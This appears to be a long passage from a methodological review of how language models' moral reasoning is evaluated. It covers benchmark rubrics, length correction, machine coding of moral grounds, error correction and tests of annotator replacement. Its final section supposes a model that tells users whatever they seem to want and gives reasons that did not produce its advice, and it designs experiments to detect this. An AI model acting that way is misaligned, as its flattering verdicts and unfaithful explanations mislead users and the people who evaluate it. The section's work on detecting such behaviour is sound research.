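| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 50.8 | 48.8 | 47.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 72.0 | 69.9 |
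| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 | 74.3 |
| Average of all 14 | 55.0 | 52.7 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 | 72.3 |

Models did worst on logical process, which covers how a response weighs and combines considerations. (The paper's text reports this average as 41.5, but the rows of its table average 47.9.) They did best on harmlessness, perhaps partly because its criteria are easier to meet. Both harmlessness criteria in the expedition rubric describe something to avoid, and a vague trace avoids it by default.

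Larger models had no clear advantage. In the Claude, GPT-oss and Qwen families, the smallest model had the best trace score. Trace scores had little correlation with scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge (-0.245 to 0.216).

Gemini 2.5 Pro came last on traces but scored above average on final responses, perhaps because the judge received only summaries of its traces. In a scenario about an AI chess tutor, its trace contains lines such as "I'm now analyzing the impact of the AI on various stakeholders" without the analysis. Claude Opus 4.1 had a similar gap on helpfulness, scoring 32.3 on traces and 67.4 on final responses. One of its traces included a plan to give a balanced analysis with practical solutions, but the judge gave no credit for the plan. The final-response scores are a better guide to the advice that users receive.

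A companion set of 150 scenarios tests whether models can reason within a named moral theory. Average trace scores were 65.9 for Kantian deontology, 64.8 for act utilitarianism, 62.6 for Scanlon's contractualism, 58.0 for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7 for Gauthier's contractarianism. Chiu and colleagues suggest that models favour the first two because of the academic literature or their training. But each theory had its own 30 scenarios and rubrics, so the Kantian rubrics may have been easier to satisfy. The significance test compared model averages without allowing for differences between scenarios.

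### Length

Longer responses have more chances to meet a criterion, so the benchmark also reports a length-corrected score, MoReBench-Hard:

$$\bar{s}_{LC} = \bar{s} \times \frac{1000}{l}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is a model's average score and $l$ is its average length in characters. A model with 70 points at 2,000 characters drops to 35. One with 50 points at 500 characters rises to 100, and a still shorter one could exceed 100. Applied to the sister example, the formula gives Answer A (about 210 characters) roughly 340 points and Answer B (about 75 characters) roughly 380, so the answer that earned fewer points comes out ahead.

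The correction assumes that half the text would earn half the points. The first few sentences probably meet the easiest criteria and later ones add less, in which case dividing by length lowers the scores of long responses far too much. The results on MoReBench-Hard suggest this, since the six models with the shortest traces take the first six places, in order of length. The correction moves Claude Opus 4.1 from tenth place to first and Qwen3-30B from first to eighth.

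Correcting for length may also inflate the correlation between the scores for traces and final responses. It is 0.47 (p = 0.08) with the correction, which the researchers call moderate and positive, and 0.21 (p = 0.47) without it. If some models write briefly in both texts, dividing both scores by length could produce much of this difference. Asking every model for the same length would be fairer, and the researchers did roughly this when they tested their judges on responses of about 500 words.

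### Good reasoning for opposite verdicts

A rubric should reward good reasoning, whatever verdict it supports. To test this, Chiu and colleagues asked six experts to write three pieces of reasoning for each of 30 scenarios, all defending a randomly assigned verdict. The low-quality piece was meant to resemble an average middle-school pupil's work, the medium-quality piece a college student's and the high-quality piece a trained philosopher's. Five other experts wrote high-quality reasoning for the opposite verdict.

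The judge gave significantly different scores to the three levels of quality, which shows that the rubrics can detect large differences. However, writers were instructed to ignore important considerations when producing the low-quality reasoning, and this is the kind of flaw a rubric detects.

The high-quality pieces scored 0.53 for the assigned verdicts and 0.55 for the opposite ones, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.56). The researchers conclude that the rubrics don't favour one verdict over another, but the test couldn't have detected most bias of this kind. If every rubric gave 20 extra points to one of the two verdicts, the averages would still be nearly equal, because the first group received its verdicts at random and the favoured ones would be split about evenly between the groups. A better test would compare the two pieces within each scenario and measure the size of the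 gap, regardless of which piece scored higher.

The same pieces are also a small human baseline. If 0.53 and 0.55 mean 53 and 55 on the 100-point scale, philosophers trying to reason well in 500 words scored below the average for the models' final responses, though those responses were longer. A score of 60 would then not be evidence that a model reasons worse than people.

### The reply: asking models to write the rubrics

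In their June 2026 reply, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar argue that the benchmark gave people and models different tasks. The experts listed everything a good analysis might include, while the models each wrote one analysis, which has to leave things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the experts' task of writing rubrics, using 100 scenarios. GPT-oss-120b then decided whether each human criterion made the same point as something in the model's rubric.

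| Model | Human criteria covered by the model's rubric (weighted %) | Score of the model's open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Their second argument is that the models' rubrics contained many points the experts had missed. Across 11 models and 100 scenarios chosen to favour the experts, they counted 5,748 criteria that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the experts'. In one scenario, a music journalist is deciding whether to write a retrospective about a band whose singer faces allegations of misconduct. The model's rubric included the point that his lifelong fandom could bias him, which the experts' rubric lacked, but it left out their points that the other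 band members might be blameless and that someone else would write the article if he refused.

Finally, Zhu and Lazar argue that many of the human-written criteria are too narrow. The benchmark's instructions required criteria that most good responses would meet, whatever line of argument they took. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 public criteria against this rule and rewrite those that failed, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. This process changed 44 per cent of the criteria. Rescoring the same responses against the revised criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

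### Do long, general lists match too easily?

The small models' results give reason to doubt the coverage figures. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B covered more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their open answers scored about 18 points lower. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have enough moral knowledge, but the test may also have been too easy.

The prompt for every rubric specified at least 20 criteria that would suit most good responses, which encourages general criteria. In the sister example, a model could write "Considers the consequences for everyone affected" without identifying money as an issue. A judge looking for "the same underlying evaluative point" might still accept this as a match for "Identifies what the sister could lose". With 20 or 30 such general criteria, few human criteria would go unmatched.

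Zhu and Lazar report no control that compares the human criteria for one scenario with a model's rubric for an unrelated scenario. Such a control would help show how many matches come from general entries. If coverage stayed at 60 per cent, most of them would. Correcting for this baseline, as kappa corrects for chance, would turn a coverage of 85 per cent into $(0.85-0.60)/(1-0.60) \approx 0.63$.

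In their figures, coverage seems to depend heavily on the method of matching. When they compared the wording of criteria numerically across all 500 scenarios, only 53.5 per cent of the human points had a close counterpart among the models' points. As they acknowledge, that method misses matches that are worded differently, so the true figure probably lies between the two figures. The length of the models' lists explains only part of the coverage. In a sample of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 about 28 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 23, but Opus had the highest coverage.

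The content of the models' extra points also makes them less impressive. A labelling model put 2,559 of the 5,748 under practical wisdom or framing, which includes connecting reasons to a conclusion and suggesting concrete steps. These are features of a well-organized answer more than moral considerations. Excluding that category for both models and experts reduces the models' lead from 2.26 times as many points to about 1.6 times. The experts had slightly more unique points than the models on consequences, harms and benefits (917 against 878).

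### What the rewriting changed

Zhu and Lazar are right that some human-written criteria are too narrow. One required a response to explain that refusing medication "leaves your therapist with an unclear path forward", which many good answers would leave out. The rewritten version requires a response to address the practical implications of declining medication.

The 44 per cent figure is less certain. In a check on 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 rejected 48 per cent of the human-written criteria and Kimi K2.5 rejected 30 per cent. All three judge models agreed in rejecting only 23.8 per cent, still well above the 5.8 per cent for model-written criteria.

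There is also a risk of circularity. GPT-5.4 had to judge which points most good responses would include, and the responses it rates as good probably resemble what models write. It would then tend to flag criteria as too narrow when they cover considerations that models overlook. Five models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely scored between 52 and 59 per cent on the criteria that were later rewritten, and between 84 and 88 per cent on the others. This gap is consistent with circularity, but also with the rewritten criteria having been too narrow. Having philosophers decide which criteria to change, without seeing the models' scores, would help to separate the two explanations.

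More general criteria are also easier to meet, so scores would have risen even if the original criteria had been fair. After the rewriting, the same five models all scored above 94 per cent on the changed criteria, so their scores barely distinguish them. A good test would be to apply the new rubrics to the low-quality reasoning that experts wrote for the original benchmark. If it also scored highly, the benchmark could no longer be used to identify poor reasoning.

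The original rubrics also separated models poorly. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 69.7 under them, and GPT-5.4 scored 70.2. Both versions of the rubrics mainly reward coverage, and a judge that checks criteria one at a time can easily miss contradictions between statements. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics can't yet test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning.

Their reply does undermine the inference that a model with a middling score lacks moral knowledge. It is a weaker reason to trust the model's advice, because a user reads the answer, not the list the model could have written. A model may be able to list "the fiancé could tell her himself", but this doesn't help the brother if its answer leaves the option out.

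### Noticing what matters

Rubric scores also depend on how far the scenario already identifies the morally relevant features. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all the studies they surveyed gave models cases with these features already picked out, and only one supplied a raw stream of information. The expedition scenario states that turning back would endanger grant funding and reputations, and two criteria check that the response mentions these, so a model can meet both just by restating the question.

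Kilov and colleagues designed two experiments to find out whether this matters. They used comparisons by human raters instead of rubrics. In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people answered 12 published cases. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a verdict and named any further information they would want. About 590 raters then saw pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five tasks. The analysis used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength $\beta$ such that

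$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

with the ordinary people's answers set to 0. On identifying relevant features, GPT-4o had a strength of 0.33, so raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did significantly better than people, and no model did significantly worse on any task.

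The second experiment used 12 new cases, adapted from unpublished stories to remove morally loaded language and surround the relevant features with irrelevant detail. This time no model beat people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (-0.35), Gemini 1.5 Flash (-0.21) and DeepSeek V3 (-0.14) did significantly worse than people, and raters would prefer Claude's answer only about 41 per cent of the time. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighting the features. The models gave reasons and reached verdicts about as well as people did, so their weakness seems to lie in the first step, identifying the relevant features.

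Irrelevant detail may help explain the reversal, but the cases, the human answers and the raters also changed between the experiments. The researchers picked the best human answer to each case, so if the human answers were stronger in the second experiment, every model's strength would have fallen. Giving models and people the same case with and without the irrelevant detail would isolate its effect.

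The raters' judgments were fairly noisy too. In the second experiment, an average of 73 per cent of raters agreed with the majority, whereas random choices would give about 64 per cent with eight or nine raters per comparison. Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any task, which could mean that training adds little in such cases, or that lay raters don't recognize what it adds. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results don't show how well current models would do.

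Rubric criteria could make this kind of test more precise, because they don't rely on a rater's overall impression. For the sister example, a researcher could hide the mortgage in a long message about seating plans, a difficult caterer and the fiancé's new car, mention the promise only in passing, and ask what the brother should do. Positive criteria would cover whether the answer picks up the mortgage and the promise. A negative one would apply if the answer treats the caterer as a reason for or against telling her. Before scoring began, the experts would have to decide whether the new car is irrelevant or might account for some of the debt.

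## Dictionaries, classifiers and language models as coders

Researchers studying moral reasoning can collect far more answers than people can code by hand, so they leave much of the coding to software. The tools below appear roughly in order of development.

| Coder | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | The text, and a list of words for each code | A count of matches for each code |
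| Text embeddings | The text, and a few typical sentences for each code | A similarity score for each code |
| Trained classifier | The text, after training on many hand-coded examples | A probability for each code |
| Judge model | The text, and a prompt containing the codebook | Codes, often with quotations and a short explanation |

Answer A in the sister example is a useful test for all these methods. It mentions a promise in A4 ("You promised him to keep quiet") and sets it aside in A5 ("But that promise does not cover a harm to someone else"). The codebook entry for "appeal to a promise" applies to A4 but not to A5.

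### Word lists and embeddings

A word list that contains "promise" and its other forms matches both A4 and A5. Answer A therefore gets two hits for promises and perhaps only one for harm, although the verdict depends on harm. The hit for harm comes from A5, because A3 describes the loss without using the word. If A4 had read "You gave him your word", the list would have missed it. The main advantage of word lists is that anyone can see which word produced a code.

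An embedding represents a text as a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers usually compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

"You gave him your word" would probably score high against "One should keep one's promises", although the two sentences share no important words. But A5 would probably score high too, because embeddings capture a sentence's subject better than whether it affirms or denies something.

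Mahajan, in *Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), combined the two methods. QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 32B and Gemma 3 27B each answered three dilemmas ten times, which gave 90 answers. In one dilemma, protecting the public meant disclosing that someone had a contagious disease. Each of eleven ethical theories had a word list and three to five typical sentences. If $s_i$ is an answer's similarity to the sentences for theory $i$, and $d_i$ is its score on the word list, the combined score is

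$$v_i = s_i + 0.4\,d_i$$

Mahajan then scaled the eleven scores to add up to 1 and grouped the answers by their profiles. Three groups emerged, which he called rule-based, balanced and pragmatic.

The study reports no comparison with human codes, so it is unclear whether the profiles measure moral reasoning. Mahajan chose the weight of 0.4 because it gave consistent groups, but differences in writing style could also produce consistent groups. When he removed the word lists, agreement between the new and old groupings was 0.475, where 1 means identical and 0 means chance level. A good many answers therefore changed groups, though he considers the result evidence of robustness.

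The profiles were also very flat. Their average entropy, a measure of spread, was about 2.8 bits for every model, the same as for an answer that drew equally on seven theories. Few answers do that, so the flatness probably arises because almost any sentence about ethics is somewhat similar to the typical sentences of most theories.

Word overlap is also a poor way to compare explanations with one another. In *Advancing Automated Ethical Profiling in SE*, Migliarini, Memon and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models 30 everyday scenarios, such as handing a lost wallet to the police. Each model chose the most applicable theory from utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, judged whether the act was acceptable and briefly explained why. On average, 86.7 per cent of the models agreed on the verdict and 73.3 per cent on the theory. But their explanations had an average similarity of only 0.11 on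 a measure that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

Nearly all the explanations were single sentences, and two short sentences can easily make the same point in different words. The models whose explanations stood out most, from Cohere and DeepSeek, differed in wordiness and sentence structure rather than in their ethics. The researchers also ran a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. One of its twelve topics combined "rules" and "duties", which belong to deontology, with "courage" and "solidarity", which belong to virtue ethics.

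When Migliarini and colleagues read 180 of the explanations themselves, over 90 per cent fitted the theory the model had chosen. This figure is probably somewhat high, because they had already excluded outliers. The test was also easy to pass, because an explanation could fit more than one theory. For example, one model approved of the person who handed in the wallet because that person "acts with respect for others' property and integrity", which would fit either deontology or virtue ethics.

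### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from hand-coded texts which patterns of wording go with each code. If it receives one statement at a time, it can't take A5 into account when it codes A4. If it receives the whole answer, and its training examples include promises that a writer mentions and then sets aside, it could learn to code these differently from other promises.

Mahajan notes that such classifiers outperform simple word lists but are opaque and depend on their training data. This is a problem for moral advice because many existing hand-coded collections consist of tweets or online debates. The best EthiX classifier, for instance, did worse on debates that were not in its training data. But researchers can store a classifier and run the same version years later, which they cannot always do with a commercial language model.

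### The parts of a judge prompt

A judge model needs no training on coded examples, because the prompt contains the coding rules. A prompt for coding "appeal to a promise" could have these parts.

| Part | Possible wording | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Read the whole answer, then code each numbered statement. | Lets the judge use A5 when it codes A4 |
| Definition | The statement treats the fact that someone gave their word as a reason for or against an option. | States what counts |
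| Exclusions | Do not code a statement that only retells the user's story or denies that the promise counts. | Rules out A5 |
| Examples | A clear case, a clear non-case and a borderline case, each with its code. | Shows where the boundary lies |
| Treatment | State whether the answer relies on the promise, outweighs it or says it does not apply. | Records what happens to the promise after A4 |
| Quoted evidence | Copy the exact words that justify the code. | Makes the code easy to check |
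| Output format | Return one record per statement with these named fields. | Lets a program read the results |
| None of these | Use "none" if there is no moral reason, and "other" if there is one that the list lacks. | Prevents forced choices |

With these instructions, a judge can code A4 as an appeal to a promise and record that the answer says the promise doesn't apply, which a word list can't record. A program can also reject any code whose quoted words don't appear in the answer. A genuine quotation can still be irrelevant to the code, so people should read a sample.

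Keeping "none" and "other" separate shows whether the list of codes is too short. If a judge marks 30 per cent of statements as "other", the list needs more entries. Without an "other" option, the judge would assign those statements to the nearest code, and researchers would not notice that codes were missing.

Becker and colleagues compared different prompts for detecting moralizations in their German texts. The scores below are macro-F1.

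| Model | Short instruction | Detailed steps | Detailed steps and ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The detailed prompts defined a moralization by three criteria: a moral value, a demand, and an argumentative link between them. These prompts helped every model, while adding examples helped one and hurt others. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found instead that four examples improved nearly every judge tested, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45 per cent of cases. Neither examples nor step-by-step reasoning reliably helps, so researchers have to test prompts on their own material.

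### How people and models coded moralizations

Becker and colleagues also gave five models the same 150 passages and instructions as their students and experts. The models marked 59 per cent of the passages as moralizations, compared with 23 to 24 per cent for the students and 38 per cent for the experts. Measured against the majority vote of the five human coders, the models made 729 false positives and 85 false negatives across all prompts.

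Whether the models marked too many passages depends on the labels used for comparison. In the project's settled labels, which had gone through several rounds of review, 73 of the 150 passages (49 per cent) were moralizations. Compared with these labels, the models marked about 10 percentage points too many passages and the experts about 11 too few. Some of the 729 false positives are therefore probably moralizations that the five people missed.

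The researchers conclude that models rely strongly on surface cues. Of the passages that nearly everyone marked as moralizations, 90 per cent contained at least five moral words and 71 per cent contained modal verbs such as "should" or "must". Of the passages that nearly everyone rejected, 25 and 22 per cent did. The cues are thus more common in moralizing passages, but these comparisons can't show that models depend on them more than people do, because people and models agreed on all these passages.

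The errors are stronger evidence. Many false positives were neutral passages that contained words like "duty" or "responsibility", sometimes inside a quotation. Most of the demands that models missed were implicit (43 of 51). A judge that made the same errors would tend to code "You say you promised him" as an appeal to a promise, although the sentence only retells the user's story. It would also tend to miss a promise that an answer only hints at.

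Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small 3.2 were the two weakest models at detecting moralizations but also the most consistent across prompts, so consistent coding does not prove that the codes are correct.

### How coder error changes a finding

Two figures describe a coder's errors on a yes-or-no code. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of true cases that the coder finds, and specificity, $Sp$, is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves uncoded. If the true share of answers with the code is $p$, the coder reports

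$$q = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

The first term is the true cases it finds and the second is its false positives. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, and two models appeal to a promise in 30 and 50 per cent of their answers:

$$0.85 \times 0.30 + 0.10 \times 0.70 = 0.325$$

$$0.85 \times 0.50 + 0.10 \times 0.50 = 0.475$$

The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 15, because errors of this kind multiply every gap by $Se + Sp - 1$, which is 0.75 here. The judge would still score well on the usual measures. On the first model's answers, its accuracy would be 88.5 per cent, its kappa 0.73 and its F1 about 0.82, the same F1 as the judge in MoralLens.

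Solving the equation for $p$ gives a correction:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

The correction converts 0.325 and 0.475 to 0.30 and 0.50. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, trace corrections based on a hand-checked sample back to a 1970 paper on screening for bacteria in urine.

The correction can fail badly when one model's style leads the judge to make more errors. Suppose models X and Y both appeal to a promise in 40 per cent of their answers. Model X writes plainly, and the judge has the same error rates as before. Model Y often restates the user's story in solemn language, so the judge finds 90 per cent of Y's real appeals but also reports an appeal in 25 per cent of Y's answers that contain none.

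| | Model X | Model Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Share the judge reports | 40% | 51% | 11 points |
| Corrected with X's error rates | 40% | 54.7% | 14.7 points |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Applying X's error rates to both models makes the false gap larger. Averaging the two sets of rates would give a gap of almost 16 points. The correction therefore needs separate error rates for each model. The check on the judge in MoralLens used answers from only two of the dozens of models, so it can't rule out a similar problem.

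### Combining machine codes with a hand-coded sample

Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, avoids having to estimate sensitivity and specificity. Researchers code all the texts by machine, and experts code a random sample. For each text $i$, the method calculates an adjusted code:

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

Here $\hat{g}_i$ is a prediction of the expert's code, based on the machine code and any other known features of the text. $Y_i$ is the expert's code, $R_i$ is 1 if an expert coded the text and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the text was chosen for expert coding.

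Suppose a judge finds an appeal to a promise in 475 of a model's 1,000 answers, and an expert codes 100 answers chosen at random. Using the judge's codes as the predictions, the expert finds 8 appeals that the judge missed and rejects 5 that it reported. Each hand-coded answer stands for ten, so the estimate is

$$\frac{475 + 10 \times (8 - 5)}{1000} = 50.5\%$$

The adjusted code for a single answer can look absurd (10 for a missed appeal, -9 for a false positive), but the average is right. The full method trains a model to make the predictions. It splits the texts into groups and predicts the codes in each group with a model trained on the other groups, so no text's own expert code affects its prediction.

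The estimate stays unbiased in large samples however bad the machine codes are, as long as the researchers know each text's chance of selection and that chance is never zero. Better machine codes make the estimate more precise. In the example, the 95 per cent interval extends about 7 points either side of the estimate, compared with about 10 with the expert's 100 codes alone.

Even accurate machine codes can mislead if they are not adjusted. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a coder with 90 per cent accuracy produced 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time, because its errors varied with the characteristics under study. When they used the language model Flan-UL2 to estimate the share of misinformation in a dataset, its codes were 77.6 per cent accurate, but the estimate was off by 9 points. Adding 100 expert labels removed the bias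 and reduced the typical error to 4.3 points, against 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On toxic language, where the model was only 56.6 per cent accurate, combining its codes with expert labels reduced the error only slightly, from 5.0 to 4.9 points.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, works similarly. In its basic form, it adjusts the estimate from the machine codes by the average difference between human and machine codes in the hand-coded sample. Both methods treat the human codes as correct, so the adjusted estimate reproduces any misreading the experts share.

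### When the choice of judge decides the result

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often machine coding leads to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science studies with 18 models and several prompts, then used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human codes supported.

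Even the larger models, with 70 billion parameters or more, led to wrong conclusions for about 31 per cent of hypotheses, and the smallest models did so for 50 per cent. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for classifying ideology and framing with some models and prompts. Coding moral grounds is probably more like classifying ideology than detecting humour, because it depends on what a writer treats as a reason. High agreement between human coders didn't predict a lower risk.

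Researchers could also often get the result they wanted by choosing among the models and a few reworded prompts. Some combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect for 94.4 per cent of hypotheses where the human codes showed none, and reversed the effect in 68.3 per cent of cases where the human codes showed a real one. Yet prompt choices accounted for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation in risk. These findings are compatible because no style of prompt is safer on average, but someone who tries several can pick the one that gives the desired result.

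The strongest predictor of error was how close a result was to the threshold for statistical significance. For p-values near 0.05, error rates approached 70 per cent. A second team of human coders would also overturn some of these borderline results, so not all of the risk is specific to language models.

Baumann and colleagues found that corrections such as design-based supervised learning brought false positives down to the intended level but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. This is consistent with Egami and colleagues' aim of unbiased estimates with valid confidence intervals, because such intervals are often wide. With 100 hand-coded answers from each of two models, as in the promise example, a study would miss a true gap of 10 points about half the time. Using 100 human codes alone kept false positives to about 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when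 researchers mixed human and machine codes without correction.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

A judge's F1 doesn't show whether it codes as well as a person, because people also disagree with one another. Calderon and colleagues propose a direct comparison, which needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares both that person and the model with the remaining annotators. If the two remaining annotators find an appeal to a promise and the model does too, but the left-out annotator doesn't, the item counts for the model, while a tie counts for both.

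For annotator $j$, let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that annotator if a statistical test supports

$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of machine coding. The researchers used 0.2 when the annotators were experts and 0.1 when they were crowd workers. A model passes if it beats at least half the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

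At least one of the six models passed on nine of ten datasets, but results varied within datasets. In a study of emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity and failed on four of the ten aspects. A model that passes on the code "harm" may therefore fail on "promise", so each code needs its own test.

A judge can pass the basic test without ever assigning a rare code. Suppose 5 of 100 answers appeal to a promise, three people agree on every answer, and the judge never assigns the code. The judge ties with each person on 95 answers, so $\rho^f_j = 0.95$ and $\rho^h_j = 1$. The gap of 0.05 is small enough to pass even with an allowance of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, which researchers who code moral grounds will often need.

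*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that would reject the useless judge. The new test replaces one randomly chosen human code per item with the model's code, recalculates Krippendorff's alpha and repeats this on many resampled sets of items. In the example, alpha would fall from 1 to about 0.48. By default, a model passes only if disagreement rises by no more than 10 per cent, so when people reach an alpha of 0.60, the group that includes the model must reach about 0.56. The test also works when different people coded different items.

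Across 20 datasets, 18 models passed the test in 35.3 per cent of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The pass rate was 47.3 per cent with the best of five prompting techniques for each model, but picking the best of several attempts makes passing easier. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that people share little judgment for a model to match.

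A judge that passes either test may still be unreliable for comparing models, because it could pass on a mixed set of answers while making most of its errors on one model's answers.

### Drawing the validation sample

A validation sample is the set of answers that people code to check the machine's coding. It should be a random sample of the answers under study, drawn separately for each model being compared. It must include answers in which the judge found nothing, because any cases it missed will be among them. The human coders shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or how the judge coded it.

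As with a codebook pilot, the answers used to improve the prompt can't also serve as the validation sample. Researchers should settle on the judge's version and the prompt before the final check. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering these choices in advance and reporting every combination tried.

The necessary sample size depends on the number of true cases. If 30 of 100 answers contain an appeal to a promise, a measured sensitivity of 0.85 is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 200 true cases. For rare codes, researchers can save work by sampling more heavily from answers that the judge flagged, provided they record each answer's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

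For each code and each model, researchers should publish the four counts of agreement and disagreement between human and judge, so that readers can calculate sensitivity and specificity as well as kappa. If they add a model to the comparison, they need to hand-code a sample of its answers too.

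## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the verdict

Even perfectly accurate codes describe only what an answer says, not whether its argument is good or whether its stated reasons produced the verdict. Rubrics and critical questions help assess the argument's quality, but finding out what produced the verdict requires experiments on the model.

Suppose a model advises whatever the user seems to want, and the brother's message suggests he wants to speak up. The model writes Answer A. Its argument is decent, and a coder correctly records harm as the main ground, but the possible loss did not affect the verdict. If the message had sounded reluctant, the same model would have advised silence and stressed the promise.

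Answer A would then lack faithfulness, which Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe as the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. Nobody can read that process off the text, so most tests change something and see what happens to the verdict and the reasons. (Researchers can also search a model's internal states with trained detectors called probes.)

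### Three experiments on the sister example

A researcher would first ask the model the original question perhaps 50 times, because one changed answer could be chance. She could then remove the mortgage from the case by stating that the sister is signing nothing and that the fiancé cannot access her savings. She could change something morally irrelevant, such as the fiancé's name, or leave the case unchanged and ask for the verdict before the reasons.

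| Change | Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the mortgage | The advice changes to silence and the loss disappears from the reasons | The risk to her money influenced the verdict | Whether it did so through the written reasons |
| Remove the mortgage | The advice stays the same, with a new reason such as honesty | The verdict didn't need the loss | Whether the model had several sufficient reasons or a fixed verdict |
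| Change the name | The advice changes and no reason mentions the name | The reasons omit something that influenced the verdict | Whether the stated reasons also had an influence |
| Change the name | Nothing changes | The name doesn't matter | Whether another irrelevant detail does |
| Ask for the verdict first | The advice changes | Writing reasons first affects the verdict | Whether the grounds in those reasons made the difference |
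| Ask for the verdict first | The advice stays the same | The model can reach this verdict without writing reasons first | Whether the same considerations influenced it unwritten |

If the model gives the same advice without the mortgage in the scenario, the researcher can remove the new reason it gives too, and then the next. If the verdict stays the same after every stated reason has been removed, it probably never depended on them.

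When a model gives its verdict first, the explanation that follows can't have produced that verdict. But the model had already read the user's whole message, so the mortgage mentioned there may have influenced the verdict before appearing in the explanation. An explanation written after the verdict can therefore be accurate.

For a more direct test, the researcher could edit the thinking trace, changing "she could lose her savings" to "her savings are safe", and let the model continue from there. If the advice changes, the written reasoning affects the verdict. Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models and inserted mistakes into it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that how much this changed the answers varied substantially by task. A result on mathematics problems is therefore weak evidence about moral advice.

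### Reasons before and after the verdict

Samway and colleagues ran the order experiment on their 640 car-crash vignettes. One prompt asked models to reason step by step before deciding, and the other asked for the decision first. The table gives averages across all models. A positive index means more consequentialist than deontological grounds.

| | Reasons first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Index, all vignettes | 0.052 | 0.230 |
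| Index, choices by age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Index, choices by gender | -0.143 | -0.003 |
| Index, choices by social status | -0.042 | 0.103 |
| Index, choices by fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| Saving the larger group (0 = never, 1 = always) | 0.792 | 0.641 |

Reasons given after the verdict were more consequentialist for all four kinds of choice, so the data support the shift well. The abstract's further claim, that reasoning before the verdict tends to favour deontological principles, is less well supported. The average for that condition is 0.052, which is slightly consequentialist. Without the age vignettes, the other three kinds of choice average about -0.05. The sign therefore depends on the mix of cases and on which family the disputed grounds are assigned to.

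The claim also fits reasoning models poorly. Samway and colleagues coded the thinking traces of six such models and compared each with a similar ordinary model told to reason step by step. Five of the six were more consequentialist than their counterparts, and four had an index above zero.

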